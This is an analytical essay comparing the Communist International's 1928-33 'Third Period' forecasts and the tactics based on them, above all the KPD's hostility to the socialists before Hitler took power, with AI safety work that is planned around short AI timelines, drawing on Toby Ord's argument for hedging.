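# Overstated tempo: the Communist International's Third Period and AI safety work built on short timelines

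## What is being compared, and what does it mean to overstate the tempo?

The Communist International, or Comintern, was the Moscow-based body that directed communist parties around the world from 1919 to 1943. In 1928 its leaders announced that capitalism had entered a "third period" since the First World War, one of deepening crisis and rising revolution. On that basis, they had member parties treat the socialists, who were politically closest to them, as enemies until about 1934. In Germany, where the communist and socialist parties both had mass support, Hitler took power in 1933 and destroyed both parties.

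People who work on AI safety try to prevent advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophes. Some of the most prominent believe that AI able to replace the best human experts will probably arrive within a few years, and they choose their projects partly on that belief. If they are wrong about the date, or about what follows from it, some of their effort is misdirected.

In both cases, people choose a course of action based on how fast they think events are moving. The comparison is analytical, since AI safety has no historical tie to the Comintern and the two groups want very different things. No extended published version of it seems to exist. The older case is useful mainly because it is finished, so anyone can now examine the forecasts, the orders based on them, and the results.

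### The Communist International

Before 1914 most of Europe's socialist parties belonged to the Second International, a loose federation with no authority over its members. It fell apart when most of those parties backed their own governments in the First World War. The Bolsheviks, the Russian party that Vladimir Lenin led to power in 1917, wanted a new International for revolutionaries only. Jane Degras's three-volume collection of the organisation's documents, *The Communist International 1919-1943*, includes the invitation they sent out by radio in January 1919. Leon Trotsky, then one of the Bolshevik leaders, drafted it. He gave "the gigantic pace of the world revolution" as one reason to found the new International quickly, and wrote that workers' task was to seize state power immediately.

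The founding congress met in Moscow that March. Most of the 35 voting delegates were already in Russia, and only a handful of people had come from abroad. Hugo Eberlein, the German delegate, had instructions to oppose founding the International yet, but even he reported that German workers were probably facing "the last decisive struggle". Degras judges that the founders misread conditions, and adds that many eminent statesmen of the time did too. The founders later partly recognised this. In June 1921 Trotsky told the third congress, in his *Report on the World Economic Crisis and the New Tasks*, that in 1919 they had thought revolution was a matter of months, and that it was now perhaps a matter of years.

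By then they had built an organisation for the faster schedule. Under the 1920 statutes, the Comintern was to be "a single communist party of the entire world", with the national parties as its sections. A world congress held the highest authority. Between congresses the Executive Committee (ECCI) ran the organisation, and it could issue binding instructions and expel parties that broke congress decisions. The host country's party had five votes on the ECCI, while each of the ten to thirteen other leading parties had one. Degras records that the Dutch delegate David Wijnkoop objected that this would amount to an enlarged Russian executive, and that if it was unavoidable they should at least admit it.

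The same congress set the terms for joining the Comintern. *The Comintern's Twenty-One Conditions, 1920* (2022), a translation, shows how much those terms depended on a claim about timing. Parties had to centralise and accept "iron discipline" because the drafters believed they were living through an epoch of acute civil war. But the ECCI had to allow for differences between countries and make generally binding decisions only where possible.

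No such proviso appears in the Comintern's *Constitution and Rules of the Communist International* (1929), which the sixth congress adopted in 1928. Member parties had to carry out ECCI decisions promptly. They could appeal to the next world congress but had to obey in the meantime. The ECCI could annul the decisions of a party's own congress, and party leaders could not resign without its consent. The rules provided for a world congress every two years, but the next one did not meet until 1935. Until then, the ECCI set policy at its full meetings, or plenums. At the plenum of July 1929 it stripped several doubters of their posts, including an Italian known as Serra, who had denied that workers were becoming more radical.

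Foreign parties put up with this partly because, as Degras points out, only the Russians had made a successful revolution. Party leaders who could not produce one at home gained standing by association with those who had. Ordinary members were also devoted to Moscow, so rebels who left found few followers.

The terms of entry also made the split with the socialists permanent. Every party had to break completely with "reformists", meaning socialists who hoped to change society through parliaments and trade unions. Some delegates wanted each party to choose when to break. Arthur Crispien, a German independent socialist, warned the 1920 congress that splitting Germany's workers was much easier than winning them for the revolution and keeping them together. Lenin answered that there could never be a wrong moment to split from reformists.

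Germany is the main case here. The Social Democratic Party (SPD) was the old mass party of German workers, and it led the government from November 1918. The Communist Party (KPD) grew out of a small left-wing group, the Spartacus League, at the end of that year. In January 1919 government troops put down a rising in Berlin and murdered the KPD's two best-known leaders, Rosa Luxemburg and Karl Liebknecht. Fourteen months later a military coup overthrew the SPD-led government. Officials of the SPD-led trade unions called a general strike, which about twelve million workers joined, and the coup collapsed within days. A German communist could therefore point to recent events to argue either that the SPD was a murderous enemy or that its members were the only force large enough to stop the far right.

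From late 1921 the Comintern tried joint action with socialists, which it called the united front. Communists practised it "from above" when they dealt with socialist leaders, and "from below" when they approached only the rank and file. According to the second volume of *The Communist International*, the Comintern dropped these tactics in 1928 for "class against class", which treated every other party as an opponent. The accompanying doctrine of "social fascism" held that social democracy was a form or wing of fascism.

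### AI timelines and AI safety work

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability or effect. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, the philosopher Toby Ord notes that forecasters use "artificial general intelligence", "human-level AI" and similar terms in different senses. Two forecasters can therefore name different years without disagreeing. Ord's own threshold is "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes civilisation, for example by doubling the worldwide rate of technological progress.

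A timeline is best given as a probability distribution, because a single year leaves out most of what a forecaster believes. For example, Ord reproduces a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, in which 2028 is the most likely single year for AI to match top human experts at nearly all mental work. Yet Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance that this will have happened by then. Someone who hears only "2028" would not learn that he thinks AI probably won't have reached that level by that date.

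"Short timelines" here means the view that AI able to replace top experts or researchers will probably arrive within a few years. Ord, drawing on an essay by the policy researcher Helen Toner, recalls that before ChatGPT "short" meant something like ten to twenty years, which is roughly what many defenders of long timelines now expect.

People respond to these forecasts in many different ways. Technical researchers try to make AI systems do what their developers intend, and to detect when they don't. Other people train students or found new research fields. Lobbyists try to inform and persuade officials, and *The current bottleneck is political will*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts this ahead of producing more ideas. It describes stages that a policymaker has to pass through, and reports that the typical meeting with a senior policymaker begins below the lowest stage. Campaign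 groups such as Pause AI hold public rallies. Some people want to pause frontier development, either by treaty or unilaterally, with one company or country stopping without waiting for others. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes Kokotajlo's plan for an international agreement, under which rivals would publish what happens in their frontier training centres and could each disable the other's newer computing hardware if the deal broke down.

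These kinds of work take very different lengths of time to have an effect, so the date matters to someone choosing between them. A rally or a briefing can have its effect within weeks, if it has one at all. Ord estimates that a book needs about five years from first plan to real influence, and he considers doctorates, new organisations and new fields similarly slow.

### Process tempo and response tempo

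"Tempo" can refer to two speeds. Process tempo is how fast the underlying change happens. For the Comintern that change was economic crisis, and for AI safety work it is the growth of AI capability. Response tempo is how fast people and institutions react to the change, such as workers turning to revolution or governments starting to take AI seriously.

Predicting an economic crisis is not enough to predict a revolt. Trotsky told the Communist International's 1921 congress that there was "no automatic linkage" between economic crisis and a revolutionary workers' movement, and gave Russia as his example. After the defeat of the 1905 revolution, the world slump that began in 1907 crushed what remained of the movement, which revived only with the boom of 1910 to 1912. A forecaster who correctly predicted the slump, but assumed that hardship breeds revolt, would have wrongly expected the movement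 to grow during it.

Eight years later Trotsky, by then in exile and a bitter opponent of the Soviet leader Joseph Stalin, turned the same argument on the Comintern itself. In *The "Third Period" of the Comintern's Mistakes* (Trotsky, 1930), he insisted that the radicalisation of the workers was a question of fact and that leaders had to ask "With what tempo and in which direction does it develop?" He compared strike figures for France, which he admitted were rough. Nearly 1.5 million workers had gone on strike in 1920, and between 400,000 and 450,000 in 1929. The 1929 figure was a clear recovery from the low point of the mid-1920s but far short of a revolutionary wave.

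Writers on AI also describe both speeds, though seldom together. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) addresses the speed of the process, arguing that AI that can speed up research might bring a century of technological progress in a few years. *Warning shots*, another essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, is partly about the response. It observes that large advances now come from month to month, but someone who only glances at headlines sees only steady progress, much as a trackside spectator cannot tell a car doing 150 miles an hour from one doing 400.

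The two speeds are not completely separate. AI that has doubled the worldwide rate of technological progress must already be in wide use, so forecasting that event partly means forecasting how quickly firms and laboratories adopt AI. A threshold defined only by what AI can do separates the two speeds more clearly.

### From a forecast to a plan

Getting from a claim about speed to a decision takes four steps. Vyacheslav Molotov, a close associate of Stalin, took all of them in one speech to the ECCI plenum of July 1929, which Trotsky quotes at length. The table sets Molotov's claims beside examples from writing on AI.

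| Step | Molotov in 1929 | Writing on AI |
|---|---|---|
| How fast is the process moving? | The "general crisis of capitalism" is growing. | AI could bring a century of progress in a few years (*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*). |
| How fast are people responding? | The world has entered "with both feet" into tremendous revolutionary events. | The casual observer hardly notices the leaps (*Warning shots*). |
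| Who is therefore an ally? | Coalition with reformists is "inadmissible and harmful", now more than ever. | Those who take a long wait seriously should compromise less with whoever now runs companies and governments (Ord). |
| What should be done? | Communist parties should work towards mass political strikes. | There is no time to write another book (Ord's former view). |

Each step needs its own evidence, and any of them can be wrong. Molotov's rule against coalitions is an example. Trotsky recalls that in 1926 and 1927 the Comintern's leaders had defended a pact with British trade union leaders on the grounds that British workers were becoming more radical and war was approaching. In 1929 they gave the same grounds for refusing any such pact. Premises that support a policy and its opposite equally well can't decide between them. Trotsky expected a real swing to the left among workers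 to pull part of the socialist leadership along and make agreements unavoidable. So even if Molotov was right about the crisis and the revolutionary mood, his rule still needed a separate argument about the socialists.

Ord used to think that transformative AI was too close for another book to be worth writing, but he found that this conclusion didn't follow from his forecast. He puts the chance of transformative AI arriving within five years at only about 1 in 5. If a book needs five years to have its effect, the risk of being too late removes about a fifth of its expected value. That is a modest reduction for a project that was much better than the alternatives to begin with.

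People can also understate the tempo. In Trotsky's account, the Comintern's leaders missed a revolutionary situation in Germany in 1923, then spent 1924 and 1925 expecting one that had already passed. They turned cautious just as labour unrest was rising in Britain and revolution in China, and swung back in 1928. Trotsky was hardly neutral, but arguments over tempo went back to the Comintern's early years. Links' *The Comintern's Great Turn of 1920-21* describes communists dividing after defeats in Poland, Italy and Germany, with some wanting to attack before it was too late and others wanting policies for a slower revolution. With AI, people err on the slow side when they treat uncertainty as a reason to wait. Ord compares this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it will not.

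Overstating the tempo means giving fast change more probability than the evidence supports, or treating a fast course that is only possible as settled. Either mistake can be about the process or about the response to it. Trotsky wanted leaders to treat a political forecast as "a working hypothesis" and to correct their tactics as events unfolded, which is difficult in an organisation that removes people for doubting the forecast.

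Preparing for an early date that one thinks unlikely does not overstate the tempo. A mayor may draw up evacuation plans when the risk is only 20%, and someone who expects AI to take fifteen years may still work on the five-year case because so little is ready for it. Ord calls this hedging and recommends that governments and academics do more of it. He suspects that people already working on AI risk may have moved from hedging to betting on an early arrival, though he says he cannot be sure without seeing everything they are working on.

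## What did the Comintern predict in 1928–29, and on what grounds?

The Comintern's sixth congress met in Moscow from 17 July to 1 September 1928. The main speaker, Nikolai Bukharin, presented the scheme of three periods. He was a leading Soviet theorist who still headed the Comintern in name but was losing a factional struggle with Stalin. Within a year the Comintern had removed him from its leadership for interpreting the third period too mildly.

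### The three periods

In *The International Situation and Tasks of Communist International*, Bukharin (1928) dated the first period from the Russian revolutions of 1917 to the end of 1923. It included the short-lived soviet governments of Hungary and Bavaria and the factory occupations in Italy, and ended with defeats in Bulgaria and Germany. In the second period, employers attacked, workers fought mainly defensive strikes, and capitalism recovered in Europe while revolution moved to China, Syria and Morocco. Bukharin called the third period, which was just beginning, one of capitalist "reconstruction", in which output and technology passed their pre-war levels.

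The Third Period began as a description of capitalist growth, though it later became a byword for predictions of collapse. Bukharin pointed out that American electricity output had risen from 17.6 billion kilowatt-hours in 1912 to 79.7 billion in 1927, and that the world was making more than ten times as much artificial silk as before the war. He reminded the delegates that the Comintern had once expected capitalism to decline steadily, and told them this no longer fitted the United States, Germany or France. He added that anyone who thought this pessimistic should learn to tell optimism from stupidity.

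He still expected this kind of growth to lead to a crisis. He argued that factories could produce more than people could afford to buy, and that new machinery displaced workers, so that the United States had rising output and, by his count, four million unemployed. The distribution of colonies no longer matched the powers' economic strength, since Germany was a first-class industrial country with none, while a declining Britain held an empire. He expected the powers to fight over a new division of the world, with the Soviet Union and the revolts in the colonies adding to the strain. In his reply to the debate, recorded in Degras's collection *The Communist International*, he told the delegates that revolutionary situations in Europe were possible and even probable without a war, and inevitable with one.

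Bukharin therefore shared the belief in an eventual catastrophe, but denied that it was already visible as economic decline in particular countries. In the Communist International's *Theses on the International Situation* (1928), the congress kept his account of growth but added that the contradictions would "inevitably" make capitalist stabilisation "still more precarious". It also expected a new series of wars and "gigantic class battles", but gave no dates for any of this.

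### How the forecast hardened

The Soviet delegation had rewritten Bukharin's draft before he presented it. The historian E. H. Carr notes in *Foundations of a Planned Economy 1926-1929* that the Comintern published neither the draft nor the first amended version. The fullest account of the changes is in Stalin's 1929 speech *The Right Deviation in the C.P.S.U.(B.)*. Stalin was attacking Bukharin, who was nearly defeated by then, so the account needs some caution.

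Stalin said the delegation had made about twenty amendments to Bukharin's draft, and he explained four. The most important was about the economy. He claimed that the draft had described capitalism as more or less stable, and that the delegation had added that events were shaking it and would continue to. The other three required communists to concentrate their attacks on left-wing socialists, to fight "conciliators" (party members who wanted to tolerate the right wing), and to keep iron discipline.

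Stalin said the economic point mattered because the parties' whole daily line depended on whether they were living through a lull or the approach of a new upsurge. He praised the amendment "for the very reason that it gives a clear line" based on an upsurge. But a party's need for clear instructions is only a reason to want a definite forecast, not evidence that the forecast is true.

Communists were soon arguing over what the congress had meant. Jules Humbert-Droz, a Swiss member of the ECCI's presidium, maintained that it had rejected the vague formula of a "shaky" stabilisation, and that workers were striking mainly in self-defence. Stalin replied in *The Right Danger in the German Communist Party* (1928) by quoting the adopted text, which did predict "a further shaking". He argued that stabilisation was either shaky or secure, and that if it was secure, nobody could speak of a deepening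 crisis. This left out the case Bukharin had described, in which an economy grows for some years while its weaknesses accumulate.

Stalin also held that advances in technology did not count against the forecast, because they were producing the decay. If a boom and a slump both confirmed the forecast, little in the economic statistics could have corrected it.

He had better evidence on the workers. Workers in the Polish city of Łódź had held a general strike. In the Ruhr, where employers had locked out the metalworkers, German communists found non-union workers more militant than union members. But Jenő (Eugen) Varga, the Comintern's chief economist, had called 1927 the capitalists' best year since the war. According to Carr, the leaders of the Profintern, the Comintern's trade union arm, also admitted before their congress of March 1928 that the bourgeoisie had grown significantly stronger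 since 1924.

Election results were similarly mixed. In Germany's May 1928 election, the KPD's vote rose from 2.7 to 3.2 million, but the SPD's rose from 7.8 to 9.1 million. Arthur Ewert, a KPD leader, told the congress that the socialists' nine million votes were a sign of deep roots among workers, not a passing success. An article in the Comintern's journal, The Communist International (1929), later cited this warning as an example of the conciliators' errors.

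### The argument of July 1929

When the ECCI held its tenth plenum, from 3 to 19 July 1929, it declared that events had "fully and entirely" confirmed the congress's analysis. The plenum's theses contain a long argument, which comes down to six steps:

1. Employers were "rationalising" industry, meaning that they were reorganising factories around new machines, conveyor belts and faster work. They could produce more with fewer people, and millions lost their jobs.
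2. Workers bore the cost. Their hours lengthened, their living standards fell, and the United States already had more than three million unemployed.
3. With more goods to sell, the powers competed harder for markets and prepared for war. The ECCI thought an attack on the Soviet Union the chief danger, and called armed conflict between Britain and the United States inevitable.
4. To hold workers down and prepare for war, capitalists needed the help of socialists. The SPD now led the German government and the Labour Party governed Britain. Once workers had seen these parties break strikes and buy weapons, they would desert them.
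5. Workers were already becoming more radical. Their strikes were turning from defence to counter-attack, and the ECCI treated Berlin's May Day, when communists defied a ban by the city's socialist police chief, as a turning point.
6. A "new upward swing" of the revolutionary movement was therefore under way. Communists had to lead it, fight the socialists harder, and rid their own parties of people who doubted it.

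The early steps of the argument describe an economic process, and economists could check them against output, wages and trade. The later steps describe how workers would respond. They hold only if workers reacted to hardship by turning left and then chose the communists over everyone else competing for their support. A worker who lost faith in the SPD could also stop voting or vote for the far right.

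Some communists thought they could deduce how workers would react to worsening exploitation. A French trade union leader named Vassart argued that anyone who admitted exploitation was intensifying had to admit that workers were becoming radical. Trotsky replied in the American newspaper The Militant (1930) that one could just as easily reverse the argument and ask how employers were managing to exploit workers more every day if workers were so radical. He conceded that this argument was also one-sided, but it fitted his example of Britain's coal miners, whose conditions and morale both declined after they lost their strike in 1926.

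### What the doubters had to go on

Varga disputed the plenum's claim about living standards. He agreed that the working class as a whole was worse off, but did not think the statistics showed a lower standard for workers who still had jobs. He also suggested that the Young Plan, the new scheme for Germany's war reparations, was an attempt by the powers to settle some of their differences.

Much of the reply to Varga concerned what would follow if he were right. Hermann Remmele, a KPD leader, asked what would then become of the third period. Vasil Kolarov, a Bulgarian, objected that the revolutionary crisis would be a long way off. Molotov argued that if the Young Plan could ease the conflicts between the powers even for a time, the socialists would have been right about imperialism and the communists wrong. All three may have been right about the implications, but their objections did not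 show that Varga's figures were wrong.

He partly gave way and promised to look at the question again. In the same speech he told the plenum that a crisis was approaching, citing productive capacity that had outgrown sales, heavy speculation on the stock exchange, and existing trouble in agriculture and international credit. The New York stock market crashed three months later.

Heinz Neumann, a German who spoke at the plenum, reported that critics of the new line thought 1926 had been far more revolutionary than 1929. In 1926 Britain had a general strike and the revolution in China made great advances. Nothing on that scale happened in 1929.

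The parties' own membership figures were also hard to square with the Comintern's prediction. Osip Piatnitsky, its organisational secretary, gave one set to the plenum, and Trotsky compiled another that December.

| Organisation | Source | Earlier membership | Later membership | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czechoslovak party | Piatnitsky | 139,000 (1925) | 81,500 (1929) | −41% |
| French party | Piatnitsky | 68,000 (1925) | 46,000 (1929) | −32% |
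| French party | Trotsky | 83,000 (1925) | 35,000 (1929) | −58% |
| British party | Piatnitsky | 10,700 (1926) | 4,000 (1929) | −63% |
| CGTU, the communist-led French unions | Trotsky | 475,000 (1926) | 375,000 (1928) | −21% |

Trotsky also took his earlier French party figures from Piatnitsky, and took the 1929 figure from Pierre Semard, a French party leader, so it is unclear why the two sets disagree. The French party was shrinking by either set of figures. The KPD was the exception, because its membership was fairly stable, although many members joined and left.

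Membership is an imperfect measure of what workers think, because a party can lose members through expulsions or police harassment while workers in general move left. French communist leaders argued along these lines that their party's influence was out of proportion to its size. Trotsky therefore looked at influence separately. The party's vote had risen from 875,000 in 1924 to 1,064,000 in 1928, but its share had grown by less than two percentage points. When it called workers out against war on 1 August 1929, its own newspaper reported about 50,000 demonstrators in Paris, which Trotsky put at less than half of the unionised workers. Dmitri Manuilsky, who presented part of the plenum's theses, avoided such numerical tests by saying that the communists had to win a political majority of the working class, not an arithmetical one.

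The best evidence for radicalisation in France was the increase in strikes since 1928. Trotsky accepted this, but noted that the strikes were mostly in textiles and other light industry, and that workers were largely trying to keep up with rising prices. He also thought the economic upturn had made the strikes possible, since employers who are short of labour are easier to strike against. If he was right, the French leaders' position was inconsistent, because they cited the strikes as proof of a revolutionary mood while insisting that industry was close to a slump, which would have made such strikes much harder to win.

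In April 1929 the Comintern's journal, The Communist International (1929), conceded that over the past ten years revolution in the advanced countries had come more slowly than the founders expected. It still held that this was an epoch of capitalist crisis and proletarian revolution, "in full accord with the initial prognosis". But the founders had also told workers to seize power immediately. Without a date, the prognosis was compatible with almost any number of years without revolution.

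### The cost of doubting

The July plenum removed Bukharin, Humbert-Droz, Serra and the American Benjamin Gitlow from the ECCI's presidium. The charges against Bukharin in the Daily Worker's *Resolution of Executive Committee of the Communist International on Comrade Bukharin* (1929) largely concerned Soviet economic policy. But the ECCI also accused him of denying that capitalist stabilisation was becoming ever shakier, and claimed that this denial would inevitably lead to denying the new revolutionary tide.

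The plenum expelled three more people from the ECCI, including the American leader Jay Lovestone. All three had already been expelled by their own parties. The plenum also ruled that nobody who defended the condemned right-wing views could remain in a communist party. Serra lost his membership in September. In France, Jacques Doriot withdrew his proposals to work with the socialists, but colleagues complained that his recantation was inadequate. In Sweden, the ECCI deposed most of the party's leaders, and the party split. About 7,500 members stayed in the Comintern, and 5,400 left with the deposed leaders.

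This made the forecast harder to check. A local official who reported that workers were not moving left now risked his position, so reports that workers were moving left became less informative. Varga saw the problem and told the plenum that the worst opportunist was someone who reached a conclusion from his research and then kept quiet for fear of being accused of deviation.

### The forecast and the Depression

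The slump that followed the crash of October 1929 was the worst in the history of industrial capitalism. American industrial output fell by nearly half in three years, and by early 1932 about six million Germans were registered as unemployed. People who had expected stabilisation to last were badly wrong, including Maurice Chambelland, a French trade unionist who had predicted another thirty or forty years of it.

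I think the Comintern deserves some credit, because it was right that the post-war economy was unusually fragile, and the crisis that came was not an ordinary one. But predicting a crisis without giving a date was fairly safe, since by Trotsky's reckoning economic crises had come roughly every eight and a half years before the war. Trotsky had predicted that the Comintern's leaders would claim vindication as soon as any crisis came, and compared them to a man who forecasts a solar eclipse every day until there is one.

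The most specific economic reasoning came from people the Comintern condemned for underrating the crisis. Varga had pointed to speculation and unsold capacity. Bukharin had quoted a warning from the British economist George Paish. Paish said that debtor countries such as Germany were living on foreign loans because they could not sell enough goods to pay their way, and that international credit would collapse if the loans stopped. Bukharin thought the warning was exaggerated but had some basis. In 1931, after American lending had stopped, the banking systems of Austria and Germany failed in much this way.

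Trotsky did not foresee the scale of the slump either. Writing two months after the crash, he listed several possible courses. In one, a deep American crisis reached Europe later and with unusual force, which is close to what happened. In another, the United States had only a brief dip. He concluded that a party should be ready for either a fast or a slow tempo.

The ECCI's forecast of war was less accurate. Britain and the United States did not go to war with each other, and were allies in the next world war. The Soviet Union did face invasion, but in 1941 and from Hitler's Germany.

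The prediction about workers failed in most of the countries where it can be tested. In the United States, about a quarter of the workforce was unemployed by 1933, but the communist candidate for president won roughly 100,000 of nearly 40 million votes in 1932. The French party's vote fell to about 800,000 that year. British workers did turn against the Labour government in 1931, as the ECCI had expected, but the Conservatives and their allies benefited, and the communists won no seats. The British party had shrunk to 2,555 members in November 1930, though it later regained some members by campaigning among the unemployed.

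Germany gives the prediction its best case. These are the votes in national elections, in millions:

| Party | May 1928 | September 1930 | July 1932 | November 1932 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KPD | 3.2 | 4.6 | 5.3 | 6.0 |
| SPD | 9.1 | 8.6 | 8.0 | 7.2 |
| Nazis | 0.8 | 6.4 | 13.7 | 11.7 |

Some of what the ECCI predicted happened, as the KPD nearly doubled its vote and the SPD lost about two million votes. But the two parties' combined vote rose only from 12.3 million to 13.2 million, while the Nazis gained about eleven million. These totals suggest that the communists grew mainly at the socialists' expense and that most of the new anger in German politics went to the far right. They do not show how individual voters switched parties, or how much of the change was due to the Depression and how much to the way the communists had behaved in the meantime.

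## What did communist parties do because of the prediction, and what followed?

The Comintern's leaders believed that capitalism was failing and workers were ready to revolt, so they had to explain why the workers had not yet done so. They blamed the socialist parties and their allied unions, which most organised workers in Germany and Britain still supported. They concluded that communists had to break the socialists' hold before the decisive struggle began, and thought there was little time left. In September 1932 the ECCI told its parties to speed up this work "without losing a moment", because it expected a revolutionary crisis to mature soon.

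### The tactics

The doctrine of social fascism gave communists a reason to treat socialists as the main enemy. At the 1928 congress the Comintern argued that capitalists could keep power either by drawing socialist and union leaders into running the state and industry, or by setting up a fascist regime with a mass movement behind it. The historians McDermott and Agnew, in *Stalin and the Third Period*, explain that the Comintern expected the two to merge. It considered left-wing socialists the most dangerous, because they gave discontented workers a reason to stay in socialist parties. Communists therefore directed some of their fiercest attacks at the socialists whose politics were closest to their own.

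The KPD applied the doctrine in the German presidential election of 1932. To keep Hitler out, the SPD backed the conservative president, Paul von Hindenburg, as the "lesser evil". The KPD ran its own leader, Ernst Thälmann, in both rounds. SPD members of parliament asked the KPD to withdraw him, and warned that Hitler would destroy the unions and take away the communists' political rights. The KPD's newspaper replied that the chancellor, Heinrich Brüning, and the SPD were already running a fascist dictatorship. Hindenburg won the second round with 53.0% of the vote to Hitler's 36.8%, while Thälmann's share fell from 13.2% in the first round to 10.2%.

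Communists still wanted socialist workers on their side. Under a policy called the "united front from below", they invited these workers to join strikes and committees but refused to negotiate with the workers' leaders. This made some sense if workers were already deserting those leaders, since an agreement might restore the leaders' standing. But if workers were still loyal, communists were asking them to join a campaign against their own party.

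On 17 June 1932 the Berlin committee of the German Communist Party (KPD) proposed to its Social Democratic (SPD) counterpart that they act jointly against the fascists. The SPD replied that workers needed unity more than ever, but that the KPD would first have to stop attacking its leaders and organisations. The KPD's newspaper took this as proof that the SPD did not want unity, and the KPD's leader, Ernst Thälmann, later reprimanded the Berlin communists for going too far. Czech communists had had more success in April, during a miners' strike in northern Bohemia. They stopped insisting on leading any joint action, and socialist union officials joined in. Josef Guttmann, one of the Czech party's leaders, then criticised the KPD's narrow idea of a united front at a plenum of the Comintern's executive committee. His party expelled him in December 1933.

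The forecast also affected union policy. The ECCI thought workers outside the unions were becoming especially militant, so communists who organised them would not have to wait for a majority inside the existing unions. Solomon Lozovsky, head of the Profintern, called those unions "schools of capitalism" and thought communists could never win them over. In 1929 the ECCI told communists to keep working inside the existing unions, but also allowed them to form new ones under certain conditions. Few parties had enough people in the factories to do both.

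In Czechoslovakia, where communists already led separate unions, many union officials resisted the new line. The unions split, and almost half their members eventually returned to the socialist unions, leaving about 80,000 in the communist ones. In Germany, Lozovsky reported in April 1931 that the KPD's union organisation, the RGO, had 150,000 members, of whom 30,000 were unemployed. In factory-committee elections in April 1933, socialist union candidates won 73.4% of the vote, Nazi candidates 11.7% and the RGO 4.9%. The Nazis had outlawed the KPD by then, which must have lowered the RGO's share, but the socialist unions were also under attack and still won easily.

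Lozovsky imagined an economic strike growing into a political strike, then a revolt and finally civil war. Communists therefore tried to call and run strikes themselves, through committees that included non-union workers, even when the unions opposed a strike or a ballot fell short. As McDermott and Agnew point out, the slump made unofficial strikes especially risky, and employers dismissed communist strike leaders first. By 1932 about 80% of KPD members were out of work, so they could demonstrate but not strike.

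### Other reasons for the same policy

The forecast was not the only reason for these tactics, because communist hostility to socialists predated it. A Soviet newspaper called Italian socialists "social fascists" in 1922, and Stalin described social democracy as a wing of fascism in 1924. The forecast made this hostility seem more urgent.

The policy also helped Stalin defeat Bukharin. McDermott and Agnew think Stalin almost certainly did not believe that capitalism was about to collapse. They suggest that the attacks on the SPD were so bitter above all because the party favoured closer ties with the Western powers, and Soviet leaders feared a Franco-German alliance against them. In June 1929 Stalin's foreign minister, Georgy Chicherin, wrote to him that the outcry about social fascism was "preposterous nonsense" and would ruin the Comintern.

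The Comintern also did not act as though revolution was months away, and it planned no uprisings outside China. In February 1930 Manuilsky told the ECCI's leaders that there was not yet a revolutionary situation, and they began to criticise members who took the revolutionary language too literally. The leaders treated revolution as close enough to rule out alliances with socialists, but not close enough to justify an insurrection.

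Many ordinary communists believed the forecast, and it helped persuade them to carry out the policy. But the leaders had other motives, so a more cautious forecast alone might not have changed the policy.

### Germany from May Day to Hitler

Berlin's trade unions usually organised the city's May Day demonstration. In 1929 the KPD decided to hold its own, and the SPD police chief, Karl Zörgiebel, banned all outdoor rallies. Communists marched anyway, and fighting with the police broke out in working-class districts. According to McDermott and Agnew, more than thirty people died, 194 were injured, and police made 1,228 arrests.

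The killings convinced many communists that "social fascism" was an accurate description. Some in the KPD disagreed. Arthur Ewert argued that using force against workers did not by itself make a government fascist. Other critics thought the leaders had overestimated the party's strength and called people onto the streets without preparing properly. The party removed Ewert and his allies from its central committee.

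May Day was good evidence that SPD officials would use deadly force against communists, but much weaker evidence that they would help set up a dictatorship that would destroy their own party.

In the September 1930 election the Nazis gained far more votes than the KPD. Thälmann nevertheless claimed at the ECCI plenum of April 1931 that his party had halted the advance of fascism and that the Nazi movement was beginning to decline. By July 1932 the Nazi vote had more than doubled.

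In 1931 the Nazis and other nationalists campaigned for a referendum to dissolve the parliament of Prussia, Germany's largest state. An SPD-led coalition governed Prussia and controlled its police. The KPD's central committee at first decided to oppose the referendum, but in July Stalin and Molotov overruled it. The party then campaigned for what it called a "red referendum". On 9 August about 9.8 million of 26.4 million eligible voters (37%) supported dissolution, well short of the required majority of the electorate. Piatnitsky later praised the KPD for getting its members behind the new policy within days, even though some of its newspapers had already argued against taking part.

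One KPD writer defended the decision by arguing that an SPD government facing divided workers was "a thousand times greater evil" than a fascist dictatorship facing united ones. This assumed that workers would unite under the dictatorship and still be able to resist it. The forecast made that easier to believe, because if fascism was the last defence of a dying system, a Nazi government could not last long, and its brutality might even bring more workers over to communism. In November 1932 the Soviet newspaper Pravda argued that more fascist terror would speed up the KPD's growth.

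Trotsky drew the opposite conclusion, warning in 1932 that a Nazi government would last ten to twenty years, destroy the KPD and go to war with the Soviet Union. The Nazis ruled for twelve years and invaded the Soviet Union in the ninth.

In July 1932 the chancellor, Franz von Papen, dismissed Prussia's SPD ministers. The KPD called for a general strike, but almost nobody responded. The SPD's leaders challenged the dismissal in court instead of calling a strike. The KPD had spent the previous summer trying to bring down the same ministers, so it was badly placed to ask workers to defend them.

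That November, Berlin's transport workers voted on whether to strike against a small wage cut. The Southland Times' *Strike in Berlin* (1932) put the cut at a farthing an hour and reported that the strike ballot fell short of a two-thirds majority. Communists and Nazis called the workers out anyway on 3 November, three days before a national election. Members of the two parties blocked depots and tore up tram lines, sometimes together. *Berlin Turmoil*, a press report of 7 November, credited their alliance with Berlin's comparatively peaceful election day. The two parties called off the strike after the election.

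The workers' grievance was real, and many of them wanted to go further than their union. The Berliner's *Eighty years ago when the BVG went on strike* notes that more than 14,000 workers voted for the strike, and that only 1,137 of these belonged to the RGO and even fewer to the Nazi equivalent. But the communists pursued the dispute alongside the Nazis, against a union whose help they would need to resist Hitler.

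In the November 1932 election, the Nazis lost about two million votes and the German Communist Party (KPD) gained about 700,000. The Comintern's journal described the result as a defeat for the Nazis and repeated that the KPD should direct its main blow against the Social Democrats (SPD). Twelve weeks later, on 30 January 1933, Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor.

The KPD again called for a general strike, without success. The SPD offered to discuss joint action if both parties first agreed to stop attacking each other, but the KPD refused. After a fire at the parliament building on 27 February, the government arrested communists on a large scale. It outlawed the KPD after the election of 5 March, and by the end of the summer it had banned every party except the Nazis.

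### The ECCI's response

On 5 March the ECCI advised communist parties to approach the socialist parties' leaders about joint action, and offered to stop attacking the socialists while the joint action lasted. This was a major change, but the Nazis were already destroying both parties' organisations in Germany.

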